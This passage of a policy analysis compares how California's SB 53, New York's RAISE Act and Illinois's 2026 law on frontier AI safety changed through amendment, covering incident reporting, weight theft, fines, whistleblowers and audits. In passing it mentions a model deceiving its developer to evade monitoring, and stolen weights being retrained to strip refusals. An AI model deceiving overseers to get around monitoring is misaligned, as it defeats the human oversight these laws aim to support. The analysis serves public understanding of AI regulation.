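| Redactions | Allowed, with a reason; full text kept for five years | The same | None |
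| State's right to see redacted text | None | None | None |
| Who updates the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Lowered |

The duty to comply with the framework is the most valuable addition. The July text required developers to "implement" their protocols, which probably meant much the same, but the final law lists failure to comply among the violations that can lead to a fine. A developer that promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt.

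The new duties on smaller developers are weaker than they appear. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must report safety incidents, yet the law provides fines only for large developers. Because SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller company that fails to report, this duty lacks substantive safety content under the definition used here.

The final law also requires developers to disclose less detail than the July draft did. The draft required a protocol to describe the developer's methods "in specific detail", and the report on each model had to explain why the company decided to release it and what limits it had placed on outside testers. Under the final law, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and may use summaries in the report.

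### Theft of model weights

The July text would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. Under the final law, the developer need not tell the state until the theft has led to someone being hurt and the developer has discovered the connection. For example, if someone stole a model's weights in January, trained away its refusals, and used it the following winter to help make a pathogen, the developer could know about the theft for months without having to report it.

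The San Francisco Public Press dates this change to 5 September. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that someone with full control of a stolen model can remove its safeguards by training it further. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to civilisation, called the theft of model weights a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities.

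Legislators could have narrowed the July wording without requiring an injury, by limiting the reporting duty to copying of weights or access by outsiders. That would have addressed one defence of the change, which is that the July wording was too broad. It covered any "unauthorized access" to weights, which might include an employee opening the wrong folder, and many trivial reports would have wasted the state's time. The EU code requires a report on stolen weights within five days, even if no one has been injured.

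The September amendments also narrowed the definitions of other reportable incidents. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but one that only damages property is now reportable only if the damage is catastrophic. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is now the only kind of incident a developer must report even if it has caused no harm.

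### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophic risk became stricter in one respect. The 8 July text covered incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the committee lowered that threshold to 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from and told him it seemed like a lot. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, later told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The newspaper dates the reduction to September, but the committee's July amendments already contain it.

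Later amendments to the same definition probably matter more. The July version included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model in an attack that shuts down hospitals, a person is supervising the model, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition however many people die. The law does cover models that give expert help to people making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

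The July text also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only a single incident. If a model ran 200 separate extortion attacks costing $10 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no single incident had reached the law's $1 billion threshold.

These changes affect what the state can enforce, because the law defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Many companies' frameworks promise more than this. Google's, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly assist people in major cyberattacks. A company that broke such a promise could argue that this part of its framework fell outside the legal definition and was therefore voluntary.

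### The deletion of audits

The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and would have had access to all the materials reasonably needed to do so. It would also have reported any passage too vague for it to judge compliance. A short summary would have gone to the Attorney General within 30 days, and an auditor that broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

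The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified audits by comparing developers to students, who should not grade their own exams. It accepted that there were too few qualified auditors in 2025, so it allowed more than four years for the market to develop. It expected that setting the requirement in advance would help create that market.

A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists the deletion among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns" but gives no more specific reason. A shortage of auditors would be a poor reason, since the 2030 start date had already dealt with it. Cost would not be a much better reason for companies with revenue above $500 million. California and Illinois returned to outside checks in 2026.

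The final law requires only disclosure instead of audits. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors and state how much outsiders were involved in assessing each model. A developer that used no outside assessors could still comply by disclosing that.

Without the check for vague wording, the duty to comply with a framework gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises to test every model for two weeks before release can be fined if it tests one for only ten days, but a promise to test "as appropriate" carries very little risk of a fine. Companies can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

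### Whistleblowers and redactions

The July version of the bill protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk, as well as employees. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assessed their models. The final law protects only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside testers and auditors lost their protection.

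The range of activities that whistleblowers are protected for reporting also narrowed, from those that pose a catastrophic risk to those that pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from one. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for weakening the safeguards.

California's general whistleblower law already protects people who report illegal conduct, and SB 53 preserves that protection for employees outside the safety teams. Because breaking a published framework is now illegal, an ordinary engineer can report it and rely on the general law. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the protection of employees who report a violation, and the gap that the working group identified is partly closed. The engineer has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule, and such dangers are likely with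 a new technology.

The special protections became wider in one way, because they now apply at every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. As in July, they also cover dangers from a developer's smaller models. The whistleblower chapter defines weight theft more broadly than the reporting rules do, by including thefts that result in property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees have special protection, and does not require the company to report anything.

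Legislators hardly changed the redaction clause after July. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, along with material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. No version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General the right to see the full protocol on request, as SB 1047 would have. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. The auditor in the July draft would have seen the unredacted text every year.

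The California Chamber of Commerce objected even to requiring companies to explain their redactions, and wanted the law to exempt confidential information from disclosure altogether. Under that exemption, readers could not have told whether a company had left out a password or an entire category of risk.

### Fines for a billion-dollar model

Under SB 1047's formula, a developer that spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model could have faced a fine of $100 million (10%) for a first violation and $300 million (30%) for a later one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of that computing cost.

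The comparison is different for violations that harm nobody, because SB 1047's final text allowed fines only after harm or when a risk was imminent. SB 53's July text set four maximum fines, depending on whether the developer knew about the violation, whether it was dangerous and whether it had happened before.

| Violation by the developer of a $1 billion model | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July | SB 53, final law |
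|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a report late by mistake | None | $10,000; none for a first violation fixed within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowingly skips a promised test, with no danger | None | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowingly skips a promised test, creating an imminent risk of deaths | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Does so again | $300 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The widely reported cut from $10 million to $1 million therefore affected only repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. For most other violations the maximum rose, and developers no longer had 30 days to correct a first minor violation. Industry groups complained about this and asked for 60 days. But the law ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document.

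The final law gives the state more power than SB 1047 did to fine a developer before harm occurs, but the fines are much smaller. A company at the $500 million revenue floor takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If following its framework would delay an important release by a week, paying the fine could easily be cheaper. The Attorney General might seek several fines by counting each skipped test as a separate violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations.

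The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. That calculation overstates what the law does, because SB 53 sets no fine for causing deaths. A developer that followed a weak framework, told the truth and reported the disaster on time would owe no fine under SB 53, though victims could still sue under California's ordinary liability law.

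Tsalidis thought even a low fine had some value, because companies would have no reason to comply with a law without a penalty. A developer may also worry more about bad publicity from a state lawsuit than about the fine.

### Anthropic's earlier requests

Legislators had refused four of the fifteen changes that Anthropic asked for in SB 1047. SB 53 contains most of what they refused.

| Request refused in 2024 | Result in SB 53 |
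|---|---|
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Met, except that developers must report imminent dangers within 24 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Met: the law has none |
| Exclude military operations and the catch-all from the definition of harm | Largely met: the law excludes lawful federal activity and uses a closed list |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused: employees can also report serious dangers |

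The law also comes close to Anthropic's 2024 proposal for limited enforcement before harm occurs. But Anthropic combined this with liability after a catastrophe, which SB 53 does not add to existing law.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and that without the bill companies might face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. This is a good argument for making voluntary practices compulsory, but SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a reason.

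### Who negotiated the last changes

The final amendments came in two rounds. The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file on 29 August with amendments, which appeared in the text of 2 September. Wiener amended it again on the Assembly floor on 5 September. Because those changes were substantial, the bill had to return to the privacy committee, which heard it on 11 September and gave two witnesses on each side two minutes each. The Assembly passed it the next day.

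In CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told members that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, said the last round resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had also taken part. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

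None of them has explained who asked to delete the audits, add the injury condition for stolen weights or remove contractors. When the newspaper asked about individual edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The committee's September list doesn't separate the two rounds either. The EU code's drafters, by contrast, published their reasons.

The governor's office probably had the strongest position in these talks, because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one. That does not show that his staff asked for any particular cut. Some wording did change in ways that opponents of regulation would have liked. The July findings cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, a phrase close to the working group's own. The final law states only that "there is concern".

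Even after the concessions, the main trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted more flexible incident deadlines and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The law partly allows this because the state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter.

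The trade groups also attacked the revenue floor. Citing the working group and the Chinese company DeepSeek, they argued that small developers can build dangerous models too. They were right about that, but removing the floor would not have covered DeepSeek's models of that time because, by outside estimates, DeepSeek had trained them with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Covering them would have required a lower computing threshold or a capability test, and either would also have covered more of the trade groups' own members.

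### Does disclosure produce the evidence that later rules need?

Woodside defended SB 53 as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators aim future rules at real problems. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors and their allies similarly describe the bill as a way to gather evidence about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

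The bill's history offers some support for this. The working group cited a Google document reporting that a model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and an OpenAI document reporting that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. The committee used both examples when it added capability thresholds to the bill in July. The companies had published these documents voluntarily, and within months the documents led directly to a stricter draft. SB 53 requires such disclosures, so legislators can compare companies and notice when one tests less than the others.

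The law is much less useful for learning about failures. Legislators considering a duty to protect model weights would want to know how often thieves get in and how, but the state will hear only about thefts that have already hurt someone. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and under the July text California would have received some information about near misses in AI. From 2030, it would also have learned how often developers broke their own rules.

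Lawmakers may never see some of the best evidence about catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They could reveal dangers well before a model's release. But the agency must restrict them to staff who need to know, and its annual public report covers only safety incidents. The law expressly lets the agency share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, but it does not mention these summaries.

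Enforcing the law also requires staff to examine the evidence. For an earlier version of the bill, the state Department of Justice had planned to hire eight people, including lawyers and analysts, at about $2 million a year. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September text, estimates that the Office of Emergency Services will spend perhaps a few million dollars a year on its new tasks. It assumes that the Department of Justice will add enforcement staff only if the Attorney General brings cases. The office receives the reports, but the law gives it no power to impose fines or to question a developer about what a report leaves out.

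The annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and the Department of Technology's first advice on the law's definitions is due by then. The reports will combine and anonymise information from very few companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the law covered when Newsom signed it. If the first report lists no incidents, legislators will not be able to tell whether developers kept their models secure or whether models were stolen but the thefts had not yet hurt anyone.

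## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten after it passed

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. By then SB 53 was law, and Hochul had made her signature conditional on a rewrite based largely on California's wording. Three versions of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, matter here:

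- the bill that Assembly member Alex Bores introduced on 5 March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)
- the text that both houses passed in June and Hochul signed in December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)
- the amendment that replaced it, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027

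The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. The amendment that postponed and replaced it came on 27 March. Going by the two texts, New York therefore banned the release of dangerous frontier models for about a week. The ban probably had no practical effect, since the governor and the legislature had already agreed to repeal it.

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
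|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | The same | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
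| Court orders against a developer | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | None | None |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent danger to life |
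| State access to the unredacted safety plan | Attorney General, on request | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division, on request | None, unless the new office requires it |
| Risk assessment of each model | Test records kept on file | The same | Summary published |
| Specialist regulator | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

### What legislators cut before the June vote

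The introduced bill would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year and publish the report with redactions. The Attorney General could have asked for the full version. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill reached Hochul, in one of the two reprints of the Assembly bill, which Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates to 16 May and 9 June.

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the deletion to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, also warned that developers might need approval before releasing or updating a model. The bill required no such approval, and a yearly audit would not have delayed a release.

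The shortage of auditors was a stronger objection in New York than in California. New York's audits would have started within months, with "best practices" as the only standard, while SB 53's would have started in 2030. A later start date would have dealt with that problem. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, proposed a different solution in a new bill in May 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require yearly outside checks as soon as it took effect, but would phase in the standards for verifiers. Developers could at first choose any verifier with no financial stake in them, but from 2029 they could use only one accredited by the state. The verifier would also check whether redactions were justified and identify passages too vague to test. An Assembly counterpart followed on 29 July (New York State Assembly, 2026).

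The whistleblower section was also deleted before the June vote. Bores's office believed state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. The deleted section had expressly included contractors, unpaid advisers and company officers, and protected them even when the danger they reported involved no violation of law.

Other changes before the vote attracted less attention. The June text dropped the introduced bill's requirement that a safety plan be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The introduced bill also capped fines at a percentage of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, so a company that had spent $1 billion could have paid $50 million for a first violation. The June text capped that fine at $10 million. Its fixed caps were higher than the percentage caps for companies that had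 spent less than $200 million.

The remaining change concerned misuse. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Under the introduced bill, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by someone else if its activities made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor, that the other person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable, and that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm. This narrowed the release ban before Hochul had seen the bill, since an engineered epidemic would probably involve a person misusing a model.

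### The governor's offer

Hochul sent the bill back on 9 December with the entire text crossed out and replaced. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, first reported that the replacement was SB 53 almost word for word. It would have dropped the release ban, applied the main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, capped fines at $1 million and given companies 15 days to report an incident. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it," and another saw little difference between signing that text and vetoing the bill.

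The sponsors would not accept it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the two sides seemed to be at a stalemate until legislative leaders negotiated some of the stricter provisions back in. They restored the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when a developer has reason to believe an incident has happened. They also changed the wording on safety plans to require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California's law requires them to describe how they approach it. They secured a new state office and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations. They did not restore the release ban or the threshold based on computing costs.

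Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores made the narrower claim that the deal had moved beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was not a ceiling. The amended law does go further than SB 53 on deadlines and oversight, but it has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower protections.

Both sides had lobbied hard. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* traced more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts to the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group also spent more than $100,000 on online advertising against this and other New York bills. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. In the week Hochul returned the bill, Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, began advertising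 against Bores, who was running for Congress.

The bill's supporters included labour groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions.

One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the political fund had scared the governor, which is weak evidence. The governor's offer is stronger evidence, because it went further than the local industry had asked. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, had reportedly told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups had been pressing for a text closer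 to California's SB 53.

### The objection that the bill was too vague

In a short memorandum when she signed the bill, Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her remedy was for developers to publish frameworks with "standardized criteria" and report incidents within 72 hours (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

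The June text banned releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk of disaster, but did not say how likely a disaster had to be before the risk became unreasonable. The Reason Foundation objected in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that this gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion". That overstates the problem, because the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court, and courts routinely apply words like "reasonable". Still, a developer with inconclusive test results could not have known in advance whether a release was legal.

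The ban's vagueness was also part of its strength. It applied if a model posed an unreasonable risk, so a company could not have escaped it by testing badly. Transformer and MultiState both inaccurately described it as applying when a developer's own tests or judgment showed such a risk. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. The ban and this clause were the bill's main substantive safety provisions, and the Attorney General could have enforced them with fines before anyone was hurt.

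Under the amended law, a developer can publish a summary showing that its model poses a serious risk and still release the model, unless it has committed not to in its own framework. Breaking that commitment is a violation. The amendments replaced a standard set by the legislature with one that each company sets for itself.

Hochul could have addressed the lack of specificity without deleting the ban, because the same deal created an office with power to make rules. That office could have defined unreasonable risk, for example by listing the tests a developer must run and the results that would rule out a release. Writing such rules would have been difficult and slow, but the ban could have taken effect once they were ready.

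Vagueness does not explain several other changes. Fines of $10 million and $1 million are equally specific, as are thresholds of $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in revenue. The theft of model weights was among the most concrete items in the bill.

### A short deadline for fewer incidents

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' most visible success, but the rewrite greatly reduced the number of incidents it applies to. The June text covered stolen weights, unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That condition would have excluded trivial cases without requiring anyone to be injured.

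The amended law uses California's list instead, including the injury condition for stolen weights, so the 72 hours start only once the developer has reason to believe the theft has hurt someone. Authorities trying to prevent an attack would find a report of the theft after 15 days far more useful than a report of injuries after three days.

### Revenue instead of computing costs

The June text applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The amended law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts companies funded by investors rather than sales. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had no revenue but was reportedly training large models. If such a company uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model,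 it must still publish basic facts about the model when it releases it and report incidents. As in California, the law sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to do this.

Critics also complained that the rewrite let Chinese developers escape regulation. Both 2025 versions covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), and OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. "They just let China off the hook," one source told Lapowsky. The complaint was probably exaggerated. The June text counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, but the developer had no duties until it had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total, which would take 17 models at $6 million each.

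The amended law is wider in one respect because it drops the June text's $100 million minimum training cost. That minimum, like the same one in SB 1047, would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The most important addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. California cut the specialist regulator from SB 1047 in 2024 and did not restore it in SB 53, so New York's office is the closest either state has to a specialist regulator.

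The office receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use in-house. The summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule without such agreement. From January 2028, the office will publish a yearly account of incidents and recommend changes to the law. It can pass reports to other agencies, including the Attorney General.

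Large developers pay for the office in shares set by the department, so its funding depends less on annual budget negotiations than the EU AI Office's does. They must also file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the law gives the office no power to refuse a statement over safety concerns.

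Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, which is fair for rulemaking. The office may adopt rules to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including a duty to send it safety frameworks. MultiState writes that the office will receive developers' safety reports, but developers must send the frameworks themselves only if the office makes such a rule. The office could perhaps also require reports of stolen weights when nobody has been injured. A developer might object that the legislature chose a narrower definition of what must be reported, but the power to add reporting requirements would be nearly useless if it covered only what the law already requires.

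A rule restoring the release ban would be much harder to defend, because the law authorises rules about information and the legislature had just repealed the ban.

The office's enforcement powers are narrow. It can collect unpaid contributions and fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement. Only the Attorney General can seek the larger fines for breaking a framework or hiding an incident. The law also doesn't expressly let the office inspect a developer or question its staff, so what it learns will depend heavily on the reporting rules it writes.

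### Whether alignment meant taking the weaker clause

The argument for copying California is that companies should not have to do the same work twice under different rules. If one state defined a catastrophe as 50 deaths and another as 100, a developer would have to reconcile the two thresholds in its safety plan. Common definitions avoid that work and make companies' disclosures easier to compare. Adopting California's definition of catastrophic risk also made New York's law stricter on this point, lowering the threshold from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

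A stricter rule on the same subject rarely makes companies do the same work twice. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and a higher fine costs nothing to a company that complies. Companies with large computing budgets but little revenue would not have had to write duplicate safety plans, because California's main duties do not apply to them. New York could also have used California's list of incidents without the requirement that stolen weights cause injury. Companies could then have followed one internal procedure for both states.

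New York aligned its law with California's without adopting the weaker version of every clause. It kept its shorter deadline, asked for more detail in safety plans, tripled the fine for repeated violations and created a regulator. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, but California requires a developer to describe how it approaches a risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles the risk. A company can still write one framework for both states if it meets New York's more detailed requirement.

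The rewrite left some duplication in place and added more. A developer has to report the same incident to California's Office of Emergency Services and to New York's new office, and send both summaries about in-house use. New York's office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but it cannot accept a report filed in California. A clause recognising other states' reports would have saved companies work without lowering any safety standard.

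An exact copy would also have added little protection. Lapowsky points out that a state that copies another's privacy law gives its own residents new rights, whereas frontier developers already have to follow SB 53 wherever their users live. Hochul's first offer would mainly have let New York's Attorney General sue too, which has some value if California's does not act, but it would have required little of developers that they were not already doing.

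The need for consistent state laws is a stronger argument against the release ban. The June text applied to any frontier model operating in New York, so MultiState expected it to become a national standard in practice. If several states adopted the same undefined test, their courts could disagree about one model, and the strictest court could keep it off the market across much of the country. Gounardes and Bores both thought a federal standard would be better, but Congress had not passed one. The risk of conflicting rulings was a reason to define the ban more carefully or leave it to Congress. Reports of stolen weights don't carry that risk, because a developer can send the same report to every state.

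## Outside audits in Illinois and California in 2026

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators in California and New York had put similar requirements in their bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and amendments removed the audits from the state's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In September 2026 California enacted two laws about auditors, but neither requires any developer to hire one.

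Most of the Illinois law follows California's and New York's. It uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and safety incidents, and New York's 72-hour deadline and maximum fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York.

### What the yearly audit involves

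The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these criteria, whichever is later. The requirement to have a safety framework takes effect on the same day, so auditors would have very little to examine in early 2028. The first informative reports may not appear until the end of that year.

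The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks, mainly whether it followed its own framework. That part also requires developers to publish a report with each new model, send summaries of the risks from in-house use to the state, make no misleading statements about these subjects and redact only what the Act allows. Incident reporting is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer reported every incident.

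Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, which includes experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and it can restrict copying and note-taking.

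The auditor then signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It also discloses the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act.

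An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence, and the developer doesn't have to adopt its recommendations or withdraw a model. But a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The same maximums apply to a developer that has no audit. An auditor that does poor work faces no penalty under the Act, whereas SB 53's July 2025 draft included fines of up to $10,000 for auditors.

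A company that breaks its published framework violates the law in California and New York as well as Illinois, and most companies will probably use one framework for all three states. An Illinois audit could therefore give the California and New York attorneys general evidence they have no regular way to obtain under their own laws.

### How the bill reached its final form

When Illinois senators introduced Senate Bill 315 in January 2025, it made technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill stalled that April and was revived on 7 May 2026. On 11 May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text with an AI safety bill. The Senate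 passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. The House passed it unchanged by 110 to 0 on 27 May, so all the amendments to the AI text were made in the ten days before the Senate vote.

Representative Daniel Didech, who became the bill's House sponsor, had already proposed an audit duty in two Illinois General Assembly bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) and the later *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Edly-Allen had filed a separate Illinois bill in February 2026, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, but its official synopsis lists only safety frameworks and incident reports, not audits.

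| Subject | Didech's 2025 bill | Didech's later bill | SB 315, 11 May 2026 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers that spent $100 million on computing for one model | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Audits start | No date given | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Who may audit | A "reputable" third party | The same, with compliance and technical experts | Any third party | A competent third party with no financial interest |
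| Breaches in the report | All, including ambiguous ones | All | All that the auditor identifies | Material ones |
| Must identify promises too vague to check | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Publication of the report | Within 90 days | Not required | Redacted copy, no deadline | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
| State access to the full report | On request | On request | On request, apart from redactions that federal law requires | None |
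| Ban on using or releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Court orders against a developer | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Nearly all the changes after 11 May came in the General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 19 May. The rules on who may audit became much stronger. The 11 May text required only an independent third-party audit, "consistent with best practices", and had no rules on auditors' competence or pay.

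The 11 May text would have let the Attorney General read the whole report except for anything federal law protected, but the final Act allows the state's copy to have the same redactions as the public's, including redactions of trade secrets. If a developer skipped a test and treated the details of that test as a trade secret, the Attorney General might learn that the company had deviated from its framework but not how. The company would have to explain the redaction, as under SB 53, and the Attorney General could presumably demand the redacted material in a lawsuit.

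Replacing "any identified instances of noncompliance" with "material deviations" is easier to defend. A report that lists every late form would make the important failures harder to find, and California's deleted audit clause also covered only substantial compliance. But the new wording lets the auditor decide whether a skipped test was material, and if the auditor thinks it was not, readers may never learn about it.

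No version of SB 315 included the check for vague promises that had been in both of Didech's bills and in SB 53's July draft. An auditor may still recommend clearer wording, but companies have the same reason to keep their promises vague as under SB 53.

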